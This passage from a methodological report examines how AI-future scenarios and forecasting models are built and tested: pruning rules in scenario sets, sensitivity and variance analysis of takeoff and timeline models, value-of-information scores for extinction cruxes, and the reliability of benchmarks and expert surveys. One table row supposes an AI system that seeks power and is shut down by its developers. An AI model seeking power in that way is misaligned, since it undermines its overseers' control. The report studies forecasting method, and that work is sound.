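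The office added detail back after selecting its scenarios, and some of that detail conflicts with the axes. The axis for use pairs high use with positive public sentiment and low use with negative sentiment. In the scenario AI Disrupts the Workforce, however, businesses deploy AI across many sectors and the public turns strongly against it. This mix is quite believable and makes a better scenario than either extreme would, but it means the published scenario is not one of the 32 combinations that went through the consistency test.

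As well as checking consistency, GO-Science deliberately left out any largely benign future, because most of the experts thought a good outcome would need government action and the scenarios exclude new action by the UK government. In 2026 it partly reversed this by adding Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. It says the new set uses the same methodology, but gives the number of combinations only for the old one. Six axes would give 64 combinations of extremes, or 15,625 if every score from 1 to 5 counted.

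The 2023 report's methodology chapter omits both the pairwise judgements and the list of 13, so an outsider cannot tell whether a future missing from the final five failed the consistency test or passed it and lost the vote, which would be very different reasons for a department to ignore it.

### CFG: from 512 to about ten

CFG published much more of its reasoning, so it is possible to check. It kept parameters that could alter major decisions, such as where to direct billions in investment, and then narrowed the list to nine that were as causally independent as possible. After coding each one as yes or no, it looked for pairs and triplets of values that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and it describes four removals:

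- no scalable alignment and no automated AI R&D, because misalignment matters less if AI remains less capable;
- a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead over China, without a multilateral agreement;
- powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse;
- an escalating US–China rivalry without automated AI R&D.

If these are all the rules, they leave 210 of the 512 combinations. They allow five of the eight combinations of automated R&D, alignment and rivalry; seven of the eight combinations of front-runner, US lead and agreement; three of the four combinations of open models and guardrails; and both values for useful agents, which gives 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. Most of the reduction from 210 to about ten scenarios must therefore have happened in the next step, when the team grouped combinations around "must-have" world states and merged any variation that did not seem to change the story.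 CFG says it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it aimed for a maximum of ten.

Coding variables as yes or no rules out more futures than it seems to. Suppose that AI makes research two and a half times faster, and that this alarms Washington and Beijing enough to start an arms race. Because the speed-up is below CFG's threefold threshold, the model codes automated R&D as "no", and the rule against rivalry without automated R&D then excludes this future. If the model allowed for degrees of speed-up, an analyst would have to ask how large a speed-up would worry a government.

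CFG defines a narrow US lead as less than a year in its table of parameters, but as at least a year in the pruning rule that uses it. The rule removes 64 combinations under either definition, but a different 64 in each case.

Under the table's definition, the rule mostly makes sense. An American company a year ahead of everyone would also be a year ahead of China, so its lead over China could not be narrow. An international consortium could be a year ahead of both countries, which would explain why the rule makes an exception where there is an agreement. The only possible future the rule wrongly excludes is one in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead of everyone else. Under the other definition, the rule excludes every future in which an American company is far ahead and there is no agreement, even though such futures are possible.

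The rule about open models seems to contain a similar mistake. CFG says it left out powerful open models without large-scale misuse, but the values it prints, open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 0, describe open models with failed guardrails, the kind of case it wanted to keep. The team may well have applied both rules as intended and only written them up wrongly, but outsiders can't tell because the published method doesn't list the surviving combinations. Still, readers can find these mistakes only because CFG printed its definitions and rules side by side. The British method could contain worse ones that nobody can see. An auditable method would publish the rules, the reason for each and the combinations left after each step, so that anyone could rerun the pruning in a spreadsheet.

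CFG's open-model rule excludes futures in which powerful open models exist without misuse. CFG says it excluded them because it found misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because they were unlikely. That is reasonable for a set of warnings, but a minister deciding whether to restrict open models needs to compare their benefits with their harms, and this set always pairs powerful open models with misuse. Open Frontier, the scenario in GO-Science's 2026 set where open models do best, also has widespread malicious use. A reader of both sets could conclude that experts expect powerful open models and misuse to go together, when CFG, at least, made an editorial choice to pair them.

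Outside experts saw the scenarios only after this selection. CFG recruited 20 from universities, civil society and government, without direct industry affiliations, and gathered their comments between September 2024 and April 2025. Their comments changed the scenarios. The arms race, for instance, originally led to acute conflict, and CFG added a second ending in which the rivalry lasts without open war. But people reviewing a draft scenario are more likely to improve it than to ask for one of the 200 combinations they never saw.

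### Kilian and colleagues: from 15 million to four

Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead of a workshop. They approached universities, AI companies, risk-research organisations, defence and intelligence analysts, and online forums on AI alignment. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Some respondents worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Others reported only basic knowledge, and their ratings varied far more.

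The survey told respondents to judge every condition independently, so nobody rated a combination. The researchers calculated scores for pairs by averaging. Human-level AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, for example, so the pair received 0.53. A clustering algorithm called k-means, which puts items with similar numbers together, then sorted the pairs into as many groups as the user requested. Kilian and colleagues settled on four and wrote a scenario for each:

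| Scenario | Main conditions | Arrival of advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Low capability, decentralised access, countries turning inward, misuse as the main risk | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate capability, several leading companies, growing corporate power | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many interacting agents, widely distributed, with goals that are hard to align | About 2042 to 2062 |
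| Emergence | Fast takeoff in one closed programme outside the West, during an arms race | Before 2042 |

Averaging cannot show whether two conditions are compatible. Low capability scored 0.27 for likelihood and a fast takeoff to superintelligence scored 0.45. The two contradict each other, but their average of 0.36 makes the pair look more likely than low capability alone. A separate consistency check should have removed such pairs, and Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 pairs remained after it. But their 46 conditions form only 981 pairs from different dimensions. The most likely explanation is that the model also included three "superintelligence scenarios" from the appendix, which seem to reappear in the network analysis. With these as a fifteenth dimension, there are 1,119 possible pairs, one fewer than reported. If that is right, the check removed essentially only pairs of conditions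 from the same dimension.

Clustering by score also tends to group low-impact conditions together and high-impact conditions together, which produces scenarios that range from mild to severe. Strong international governance had an impact score of 0.15 and a fast takeoff 0.88, so the two are unlikely to appear in the same scenario, although a government would want to consider a future that combines them. The paper reports correlations between ratings, such as a strong negative one between a fast takeoff and a timeline of over 40 years. But these correlations may only reflect outlooks that respondents share, and they do not show that one condition would cause another.

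The survey is also old. Kilian and colleagues first posted the paper on 6 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Because the method depends on experts' ratings, researchers have to survey experts again when the world changes.

### Why most builders give no probabilities

CFG decided against assigning likelihoods because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and study the decisions leading to it, instead of asking which was most probable. GO-Science placed likelihoods outside the scope of its report. Abdelwahed and colleagues treat every scenario in a set as equally plausible, and their program does not rank them, so that familiar futures get no advantage over strange ones. Leaving out likelihoods makes sense in a planning exercise, because a minister may disregard a scenario that is given a 5 percent chance.

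Even Kilian and colleagues, who collected likelihood ratings, do not offer them as forecasts. They call Emergence less likely than their other three scenarios, but say they aim to map the breadth of plausible futures, not to predict a path. Their ratings could not serve as probabilities anyway, because the three timeframes for advanced AI (under 20 years, 20 to 40, and over 40) scored 42, 66 and 43 percent, which adds up to 151 percent.

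The scenario builders also acknowledge much of the subjectivity in choosing which combinations to keep. CFG accepts that judgements of plausibility depend on who makes them and that grouping lost some nuance. It presents its method as a transparent record that others may improve, not as a standard procedure. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios overlap and that the real future will probably contain elements of them all, so leaving out a combination does not necessarily leave out the ideas in it.

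These replies work better for the remaining scenarios than for the discarded ones. Discarding a future as implausible means giving it a probability close to zero. CFG did that to an arms race without automated R&D, and the British office did it to some or all of the 19 combinations that failed its test. Both could publish those judgements without giving a probability for any remaining scenario. It would help to mark each discarded combination as contradictory, implausible or less relevant, because the reason affects when it should be reconsidered. A contradictory combination stays out unless the definitions change. An implausible one may have to come back when new evidence arrives, and one that seemed less relevant may be what another reader needs.

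## Which variables change the outcome most?

Scenario builders mostly choose their axes by asking experts which uncertainties seem important. When a model calculates an outcome from its inputs, an analyst can test an input's importance directly by changing it and seeing how much the outcome changes. This is called sensitivity analysis, and a toy model can show how it works and where it misleads.

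Suppose that AI will reach some threshold of ability once effective compute has grown by a factor of G. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows c-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency a-fold, the number of years to the threshold is

T = ln G / (ln c + ln a).

All the values here are illustrative, and the strength of the evidence for real growth rates is a separate question. If G = 10^4, c = 4 and a = 3, effective compute grows 12-fold a year and T is 3.7 years.

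### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves each input across its plausible range while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Years to the threshold | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, required growth | 10^2 to 10^6 | 1.9 to 5.6 | 3.7 |
| a, efficiency growth | 2 to 16 | 4.4 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| c, compute growth | 2.5 to 5 | 4.6 to 3.4 | 1.2 |

The required growth matters most. Efficiency (a) matters almost twice as much as compute (c), but only because its range covers a factor of eight and the range for compute covers a factor of two. Both enter the formula in the same way, so doubling either has the same effect. If we were confident that a lies between 2 and 4, it would move the date by 1.1 years, about as much as compute does. A ranking of inputs is therefore unreliable when the evidence for their ranges is weak.

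Changing one input at a time also misses interactions. G, which is how hard the threshold is to reach, affects T much more when compute and efficiency grow slowly. If both grow at their slowest rates, moving G across its range raises T from 2.9 to 8.6 years. If both grow at their fastest rates, T rises only from 1.1 to 3.2 years.

### Dividing up the variance

To capture interactions, an analyst can vary all the inputs together. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the outcome and repeats this thousands of times, a procedure known as Monte Carlo simulation. The influence of input X_i on outcome Y is then

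S_i = Var(E[Y|X_i]) / Var(Y).

E[Y|X_i] is the average outcome Y when input X_i is fixed and the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X_i changes, X_i is influential. S_i is the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if we learned the true value of X_i. If the inputs are independent, these shares add up to 1 when there are no interactions, and any shortfall is the share of variance due to interactions.

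Suppose the toy model's inputs are independent and each is spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over its range in the table. G then accounts for 60 percent of the variance in T, efficiency for 33 percent, compute for 4 percent and interactions for the remaining 3 percent. If the range for efficiency shrinks to between 2 and 4, G accounts for 83 percent, and efficiency and compute for about 8 percent each, so compute's share doubles even though its own range hasn't changed.

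### Finding the inputs behind bad outcomes

A planner may care more about one kind of bad outcome than about the variance. In scenario discovery, an analyst runs a model many times, marks the runs that end badly and searches for a simple set of input ranges that contains most of those runs and few others.

Suppose we count reaching the threshold within two years as bad, because institutions would have no time to prepare. Under the same assumptions as before, with a between 2 and 16, this happens in about 16 percent of runs. The rule "G is below 1,000" selects 88 percent of the bad runs, but 44 percent of the runs it selects are harmless. Adding the condition "a is above 5" lowers the first figure to 76 percent and the second to 14 percent. Together, the two conditions describe a scenario in which the threshold is close and algorithms improve quickly. Compute growth is not one of the conditions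 because its range is too narrow to make much difference.

Scenarios found this way have an advantage over those from a workshop because anyone with the model can check why they were selected, but they also inherit all the model's faults.

### What drives the models of AI progress?

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an influential model of this kind in 2023. His *Takeoff speeds report* measures takeoff mainly by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. It weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the main prediction as about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

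A key input is the "effective FLOP gap", the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI for all cognitive tasks and the amount needed for the first 20 percent. If effective compute grows 12-fold every year, the toy formula gives 3.7 years to cross a gap of 10^4 and 1.9 years to cross a gap of 100. In Davidson's model, crossing a given gap takes less time than it would at constant growth, because investment rises as AI becomes more valuable and because AI systems take over some of the research.

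If the compute needed for AGI is fixed, a smaller gap shortens takeoff but delays AGI. Davidson points out that this is because earlier systems do less to speed up research. In the toy model, suppose that AGI requires 10^6 times today's effective compute, and that growth rises from 12-fold to 144-fold a year once AI can do 20 percent of tasks. If the gap in effective compute between that point and AGI is 10^4, AGI arrives after 3.7 years, and takeoff fills the last 1.9 of them. If the gap is 100, takeoff lasts only 0.9 years, but AGI arrives after 4.6.

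How much an input matters also depends on which outcome is measured. In Davidson's model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise economic output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same. Assumptions about factories and equipment can therefore matter much more for output growth than for what AI systems can do.

The three-year figure deserves less confidence than the model's detail suggests. Epoch AI coded the model and ran it with 10,000 random draws of the inputs, but described the accompanying sensitivity analysis as superficial in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues were still calling for transparent sensitivity analyses of compute-centric models, with independent teams challenging the core assumptions and comparing predictions with events.

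Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a feedback loop between AI and the economy. Investment buys chips and research, which raise effective compute. More effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change how well AI substitutes for human work, the returns to research, the cost of expanding production quickly, the physical limits of hardware and the compute needed for full automation.

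Compute growth is an input in the toy model but a result in *GATE*. A *GATE* user who wants faster compute growth has to change one of its causes, such as the returns to research or the cost of building chip factories quickly. A table of influential inputs from one model therefore can't be compared directly with a table from another. Some of the most consequential settings in *GATE* are choices between mechanisms and have no numerical range. One setting determines whether workers who lose a task to AI all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force permanently. Another replaces perfect foresight with uncertainty about how much compute automation needs. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation.

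The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced that scenario's forecasting models in December 2025. Its new *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models did. The project attributes much of the change to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated. Some of the new model's parameters matter much more than others, and the five main sliders on its website control the most influential ones.

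A test of the earlier model points to the same feedback. When Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, ran it with and without research speed-ups, removing them delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by four years. The feedback from AI to AI research thus has the largest clearly demonstrated effect of any assumption in this family of models. A sensitivity test cannot show whether the assumed strength of this feedback is right; that requires evidence about AI research itself.

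### When the shape of the curve matters more

All these tests take the equations as given. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who read the code, argues that the equations were the main problem. One of the two *AI 2027* methods extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with 80 percent success. The method started with a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster put the required horizon at 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland put it at 10 years.

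The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40 percent to a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for n doublings on the second curve is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero, so the total never exceeds 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 45 months, whatever its starting value. The choice of curve therefore determines how much the other inputs matter. The following calculation shows this, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year and leaving out the research speed-ups.

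| Starting horizon and threshold | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

Changing the threshold moves the date by 28 months on the exponential curve but by only eight on the other curve. The last row comes from a Reddit user's experiment, which titotal reports. When the user cut the starting horizon in the full simulation to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Low sensitivity to an input that ought to matter is a sign that something is wrong with the equations.

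The 10 percent figure had no range in the original model, so the simulations could not show its large influence. On the superexponential curve, reaching the 10-year threshold takes 51 months with a reduction of 5 percent per doubling and 22 months with a reduction of 20 percent. Lifland included uncertainty about this figure in a later version.

Past data could not settle which curve was right. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to the 11 available measurements, and they fit almost equally well. By 2030, however, one curve reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. titotal also sets out six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which measurements to trust.

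| Curve | 1.5-month threshold | 10-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20 percent shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the faster pace of 2024–2025 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the long-term pace | 2031 | 2035 |
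| Growth that levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

The variance formula also works when the variable is a choice of curve rather than a number. If the five curves that reach the thresholds are weighted equally, and the two thresholds are too, the choice of curve accounts for about 85 percent of the variance in dates, the threshold for 9 percent, and their interaction for 6 percent. These weights are invented, and titotal, who chose the curves to show how far apart they could be, does not consider them equally likely. Still, the choice of curve matters much more than the choice of threshold, even though the two thresholds differ by a factor of 80.

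Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several errors in their reply to titotal and paid a $500 bounty for them, but defended the approach. They argued that some of the most important processes have too little data for a proper test, and that leaving them out would also be a judgement. They found the superexponential curve more plausible than titotal's alternative because long tasks may need few new skills. Going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks, for example, seems easier to them than going from one-day tasks to 10-day tasks. They also said that someone very confident that growth is not superexponential should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 significantly less likely. If that person accepted the rest of the model, however, they should still give it a probability of more than 10 percent.

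The forecasters are right that a simple trend line is no more neutral than a complicated model. A straight extrapolation assumes that AI won't speed up its own development, which few people in this debate believe. But if they choose both the curve and its parameters by intuition, the simulation mainly works out what their intuitions imply, and its spread of dates shows their uncertainty about the inputs, given a structure they also chose. The result is useful, but readers should weigh it as expert opinion.

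A model's structure can be tested without collecting new data. For example, titotal ran the equation for research speed-ups backwards and found that it implied progress about 66 percent faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster. The AI Futures Project later adopted a more modest assumption about the speed-up before full automation, which this check had challenged.

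### Variables outside the models

A model cannot be used to test how much a variable matters if it leaves that variable out. titotal lists regulation, total investment, public uptake and the supply of talented people among the factors missing from the *AI 2027* simulations. The forecasters used their judgement to adjust for geopolitics and the wider economy in a separate forecast. *GATE* assumes that a single benevolent planner makes every investment decision to maximise people's consumption. This avoids arbitrary choices about market structure but leaves no room for rival companies or governments. Davidson warns that his economic measures do not account for various possible delays, and that regulation or safety concerns could hold back the effects of capable AI for decades.

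The toy model shows how much omitting a variable can distort a ranking. Suppose that a political pause could delay the threshold by zero to five years, with every length equally likely and independent of the other inputs. Adding the pause to the model would raise its measured share of the variance in the date from zero to 59 percent and reduce G's share from 60 percent to 25 percent.

Modellers leave out political reactions, such as how a parliament responds to an accident, because nobody has a good equation for them. A result that compute or research feedback "matters most" is therefore a ranking of the technical inputs only, and isn't evidence that politics matters less.

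### What would change a forecaster's mind?

People can consider things that nobody has modelled, and value of information is a way to measure which of them matter. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before choosing. In the earlier invented choice between AGI in five years and in 20, suppose alignment difficulty is equally likely to be optimistic or intermediate. Waiting 20 years is then the better choice, worth 8.9 units on average. Someone who learned the difficulty first would choose five years in the optimistic case and 20 in the intermediate one, averaging 16.4 units, so the information is worth 7.5 units. If the intermediate case had only a 10 percent chance, the information would be worth about 2 units.

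A variable's value of information can differ sharply from its influence on the outcome. In the same example, the pessimistic level of alignment difficulty makes the outcome vastly worse, but the outcome at that level is −100 for both dates. Learning how likely that level is would therefore not help anyone choose between the dates.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute applied a version of this idea to forecasts. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, and asked which events would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (defined as a population below 5,000) by 2100. From the answers they wrote 75 questions with precise criteria, then asked forecasters how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

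Their measure weights the change in belief after each answer by the probability of that answer:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)).

Here c is the event, U is extinction and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Dividing the result by its maximum gives the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they should expect the answer to the question to remove.

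One superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent and the chance of a particular warning event at 0.5 percent, but would raise the extinction estimate to 10 percent if the event happened. The formula gives the event 25 percent of the maximum score. The event scores high despite being unlikely because half of the forecaster's total extinction risk lies in futures where it occurs.

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the shortlisted questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25 percent and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. The scores below are average percentages of the maximum.

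| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| By 2030, revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| By 2030, the US and China are in an AI arms race, or heavy private investment has no dominant company | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| By 2050, AI causes over a million unintended deaths and the response does not reduce the risk | 6.34 | Not asked |
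| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system that sought power | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very difficult and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54 | 10.19 |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned | 0.37 | 14.71 |

The superforecasters learned most from visible harm, while the experts learned most from whether alignment had succeeded. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which covers a related project by the same institute, found a similar division between sceptical and concerned participants. The most informative variable therefore depends on what a person already believes, and one group's list of cruxes may not change the other group's views.

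The order within each column is much less certain. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions within either group, and only four to six experts answered each question. The superforecasters' top score for 2030 came largely from the person with the 25 percent result. The other seven would average about 0.5 percent. A question about AI making purchases by itself, which the researchers had chosen at random from the low-rated half of the list, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Some of the roughly 60 questions left out of the main survey might have scored even higher.

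The evidence for the method itself is somewhat stronger. For events up to 2030, the superforecasters rated the interview questions, on average, nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). This is a good reason to ask experts what would change their minds before choosing what to forecast.

This study did include social variables, with mixed results. The arms-race question scored poorly in both groups, but the superforecasters gave their highest score to a question that combined a disaster with a failed collective response. Readers can't tell from the score which half the superforecasters found more alarming, or whether either would have mattered alone. Separate questions would have been more useful to a government, which has more control over the response than over the disaster.

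Even a question with a high score may describe a symptom instead of a cause, because McCaslin and colleagues did not require events to be causes of extinction. For example, the superforecasters on average lowered their estimate of extinction risk if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, perhaps because they took this as a sign that no AGI of any kind existed. Such a question can help someone decide what to monitor, but the answers do not show that preventing aligned AGI would make anyone safer.

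## How can the evidence for an assumed value be judged?

A sensitivity test shows how much a value matters, but whoever runs it has to supply the value's plausible range. Readers need to know where that range came from to judge it. The four grades of support used here (measured, modelled, judged and stipulated) are a working scheme, not an established standard.

A measured value comes from data. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the scenario *AI 2027* started from a best score of 72 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software problems. A modelled value comes from a calculation. In a central run of the scenario's timelines model, by the end of 2026 AI can complete coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80 percent success. A judged value is somebody's opinion. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on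 AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A stipulated value is one the author simply sets. For example, GO-Science assumes in all its scenarios that the UK government makes no new interventions.

A value of any grade can be wrong, but the grade helps a reader look for the most likely mistake, such as a faulty test behind a measured value or a cause missing from a model. Modelled values need particular care because a precise calculation can be based entirely on opinions.

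On 16 August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model of this kind. It estimates when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's main quantity is coding uplift, u, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches the required level U is

T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)] months.

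Kokotajlo's median estimates of u = 2, d = 5 and U = 20 give 21 months. All three inputs are judgments, and the evidence about the present uplift conflicts. The table keeps Kokotajlo's values for d and U and changes only u.

| Source of the estimate | Present uplift | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Study by METR, low end | 1.04 | 44 |
| Study by METR, high end | 1.2 | 33 |
| Kokotajlo's judgement | 2 | 21 |
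| Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 4 | 13 |

METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The AI Futures Project says Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has measured it.

### Does the number measure what the scenario needs?

Even an agreed figure for coding uplift would not be enough for a scenario about automated AI research. The AI Futures Project argues that doubling coding speed would speed up AI software research as a whole by much less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments.

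A mismatch like this spoiled an influential forecast that the researcher Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. According to a retrospective that a reader quotes in the discussion under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithmic progress would be 30 percent a year, and it turned out to be about 200 percent. A tenfold gain takes almost nine years at the first rate and about two at the second. Cotra had relied mainly on a study that measured progress in image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains. Frontier AI had much more room for improvement. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she was least sure of.

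Tests of AI ability can also stop measuring progress once models score well on them. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects on which human experts score around 90 percent. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023. Many later models score in the high 80s, too close together to show which is better. Someone who looked only at MMLU could mistake this limit of the test for a halt in progress.

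High scores can mislead too. When researchers hid one answer option in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing text 57 percent of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training. Some questions are also faulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in widely used tests, ranging from 2 percent of MMLU's mathematics section to 42 percent of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

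### Who produced the number?

Companies that build AI also supply much of the evidence about it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, the mathematicians who wrote problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking but released a substantially different version. Both cases are good reasons to prefer scores from outside testers, which are often substantially lower than the developers' own, though neither case proves that the companies' models were weak.

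Outsiders can't always collect their own data to replace a company's. For example, the best evidence on how far AI has automated AI research is in the companies' internal records, which they mostly don't share. Forecasters therefore use staff surveys. Self-interest can bias the answers, and even honest employees can misjudge both the size of AI's effect on their work and whether it speeds them up or slows them down. In an experiment that METR reported in 2025, experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools but believed they had worked 20 percent faster.

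Kokotajlo's doubling time for uplift rests partly on two surveys of Anthropic's staff. Estimated uplift was 1.25 in the September 2025 survey and 4 in the survey about seven months later, which implies a doubling time of roughly two months. The surveys are not directly comparable, as a footnote by the AI Futures Project shows. The first figure is a median for people chosen because they were among the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo's estimate is more cautious, at five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to them is sensible, but it means his forecast is not independent of theirs.

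The same problem weakens the project's most encouraging result, that three methods of estimating the date of full coding automation gave similar answers. The methods were based on uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete, and their agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, the same three forecasters chose the inputs for each method, and all the methods run through one underlying model. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs. Similar dates from three teams working separately would have been much stronger evidence.

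Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Their own report sits awkwardly with this recommendation, because language models made by companies central to the subject wrote most of its text. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted it from the lead researcher's outlines. The human authors checked and revised the drafts, correcting invented citations, outdated facts and overstated claims, and saw no sign that the errors pushed the analysis in one direction. Most of the report's criticisms cite published work, so readers can check them without trusting the drafting process.

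### How far does the value go beyond the data?

According to Anthropic's surveys, u − 1 doubled about 3.6 times in seven months. Kokotajlo's forecast requires another 4.2 doublings over 21 months, so it extends the trend for three times as long as the period the data cover. The growth might well continue, but the surveys alone can't show that it will.

The revenue method goes further beyond its data. So far, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project extends this relationship and then guesses how much revenue a company would have when AI could replace its programmers. No past data bear directly on that guess. The project also expects revenue growth to slow, so it uses a rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. It is open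 about these choices, and ignoring an expected slowdown would be worse, but the result depends on judgement as well as on the measured trend.

### Can experts supply the missing values?

Where data are lacking, scenario writers turn to experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers. In autumn 2023, it drew responses from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI venues, 15 percent of those contacted. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2116.

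Someone who believes that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 should expect them to be able to do every job by about then too, but the forecast for jobs was 69 years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The question about all jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption, although both questions told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe the later date as one that requires economic deployment.

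A second experiment changed only the form of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50 percent point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues could not tell which form was more accurate, so they weighted them equally. The widely quoted estimate of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and about 2057.

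Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The date by which researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the later of the two 2023 answers was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the combined answer in 2022. Researchers had therefore begun to expect faster progress, whether or not their dates were right.

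Estimates of risk have similar problems. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A different group put the chance of the same outcome *through human inability to control AI* at 10 percent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. In a study by Karger and colleagues, cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events.

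*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists several other problems with surveys, including satisficing, where people give an answer just good enough to let them move on. Satisficing might have affected a question directly relevant to scenarios. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of each of five inputs, including funding, researcher effort and better algorithms. Unusually many people answered 0 or 100 percent, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

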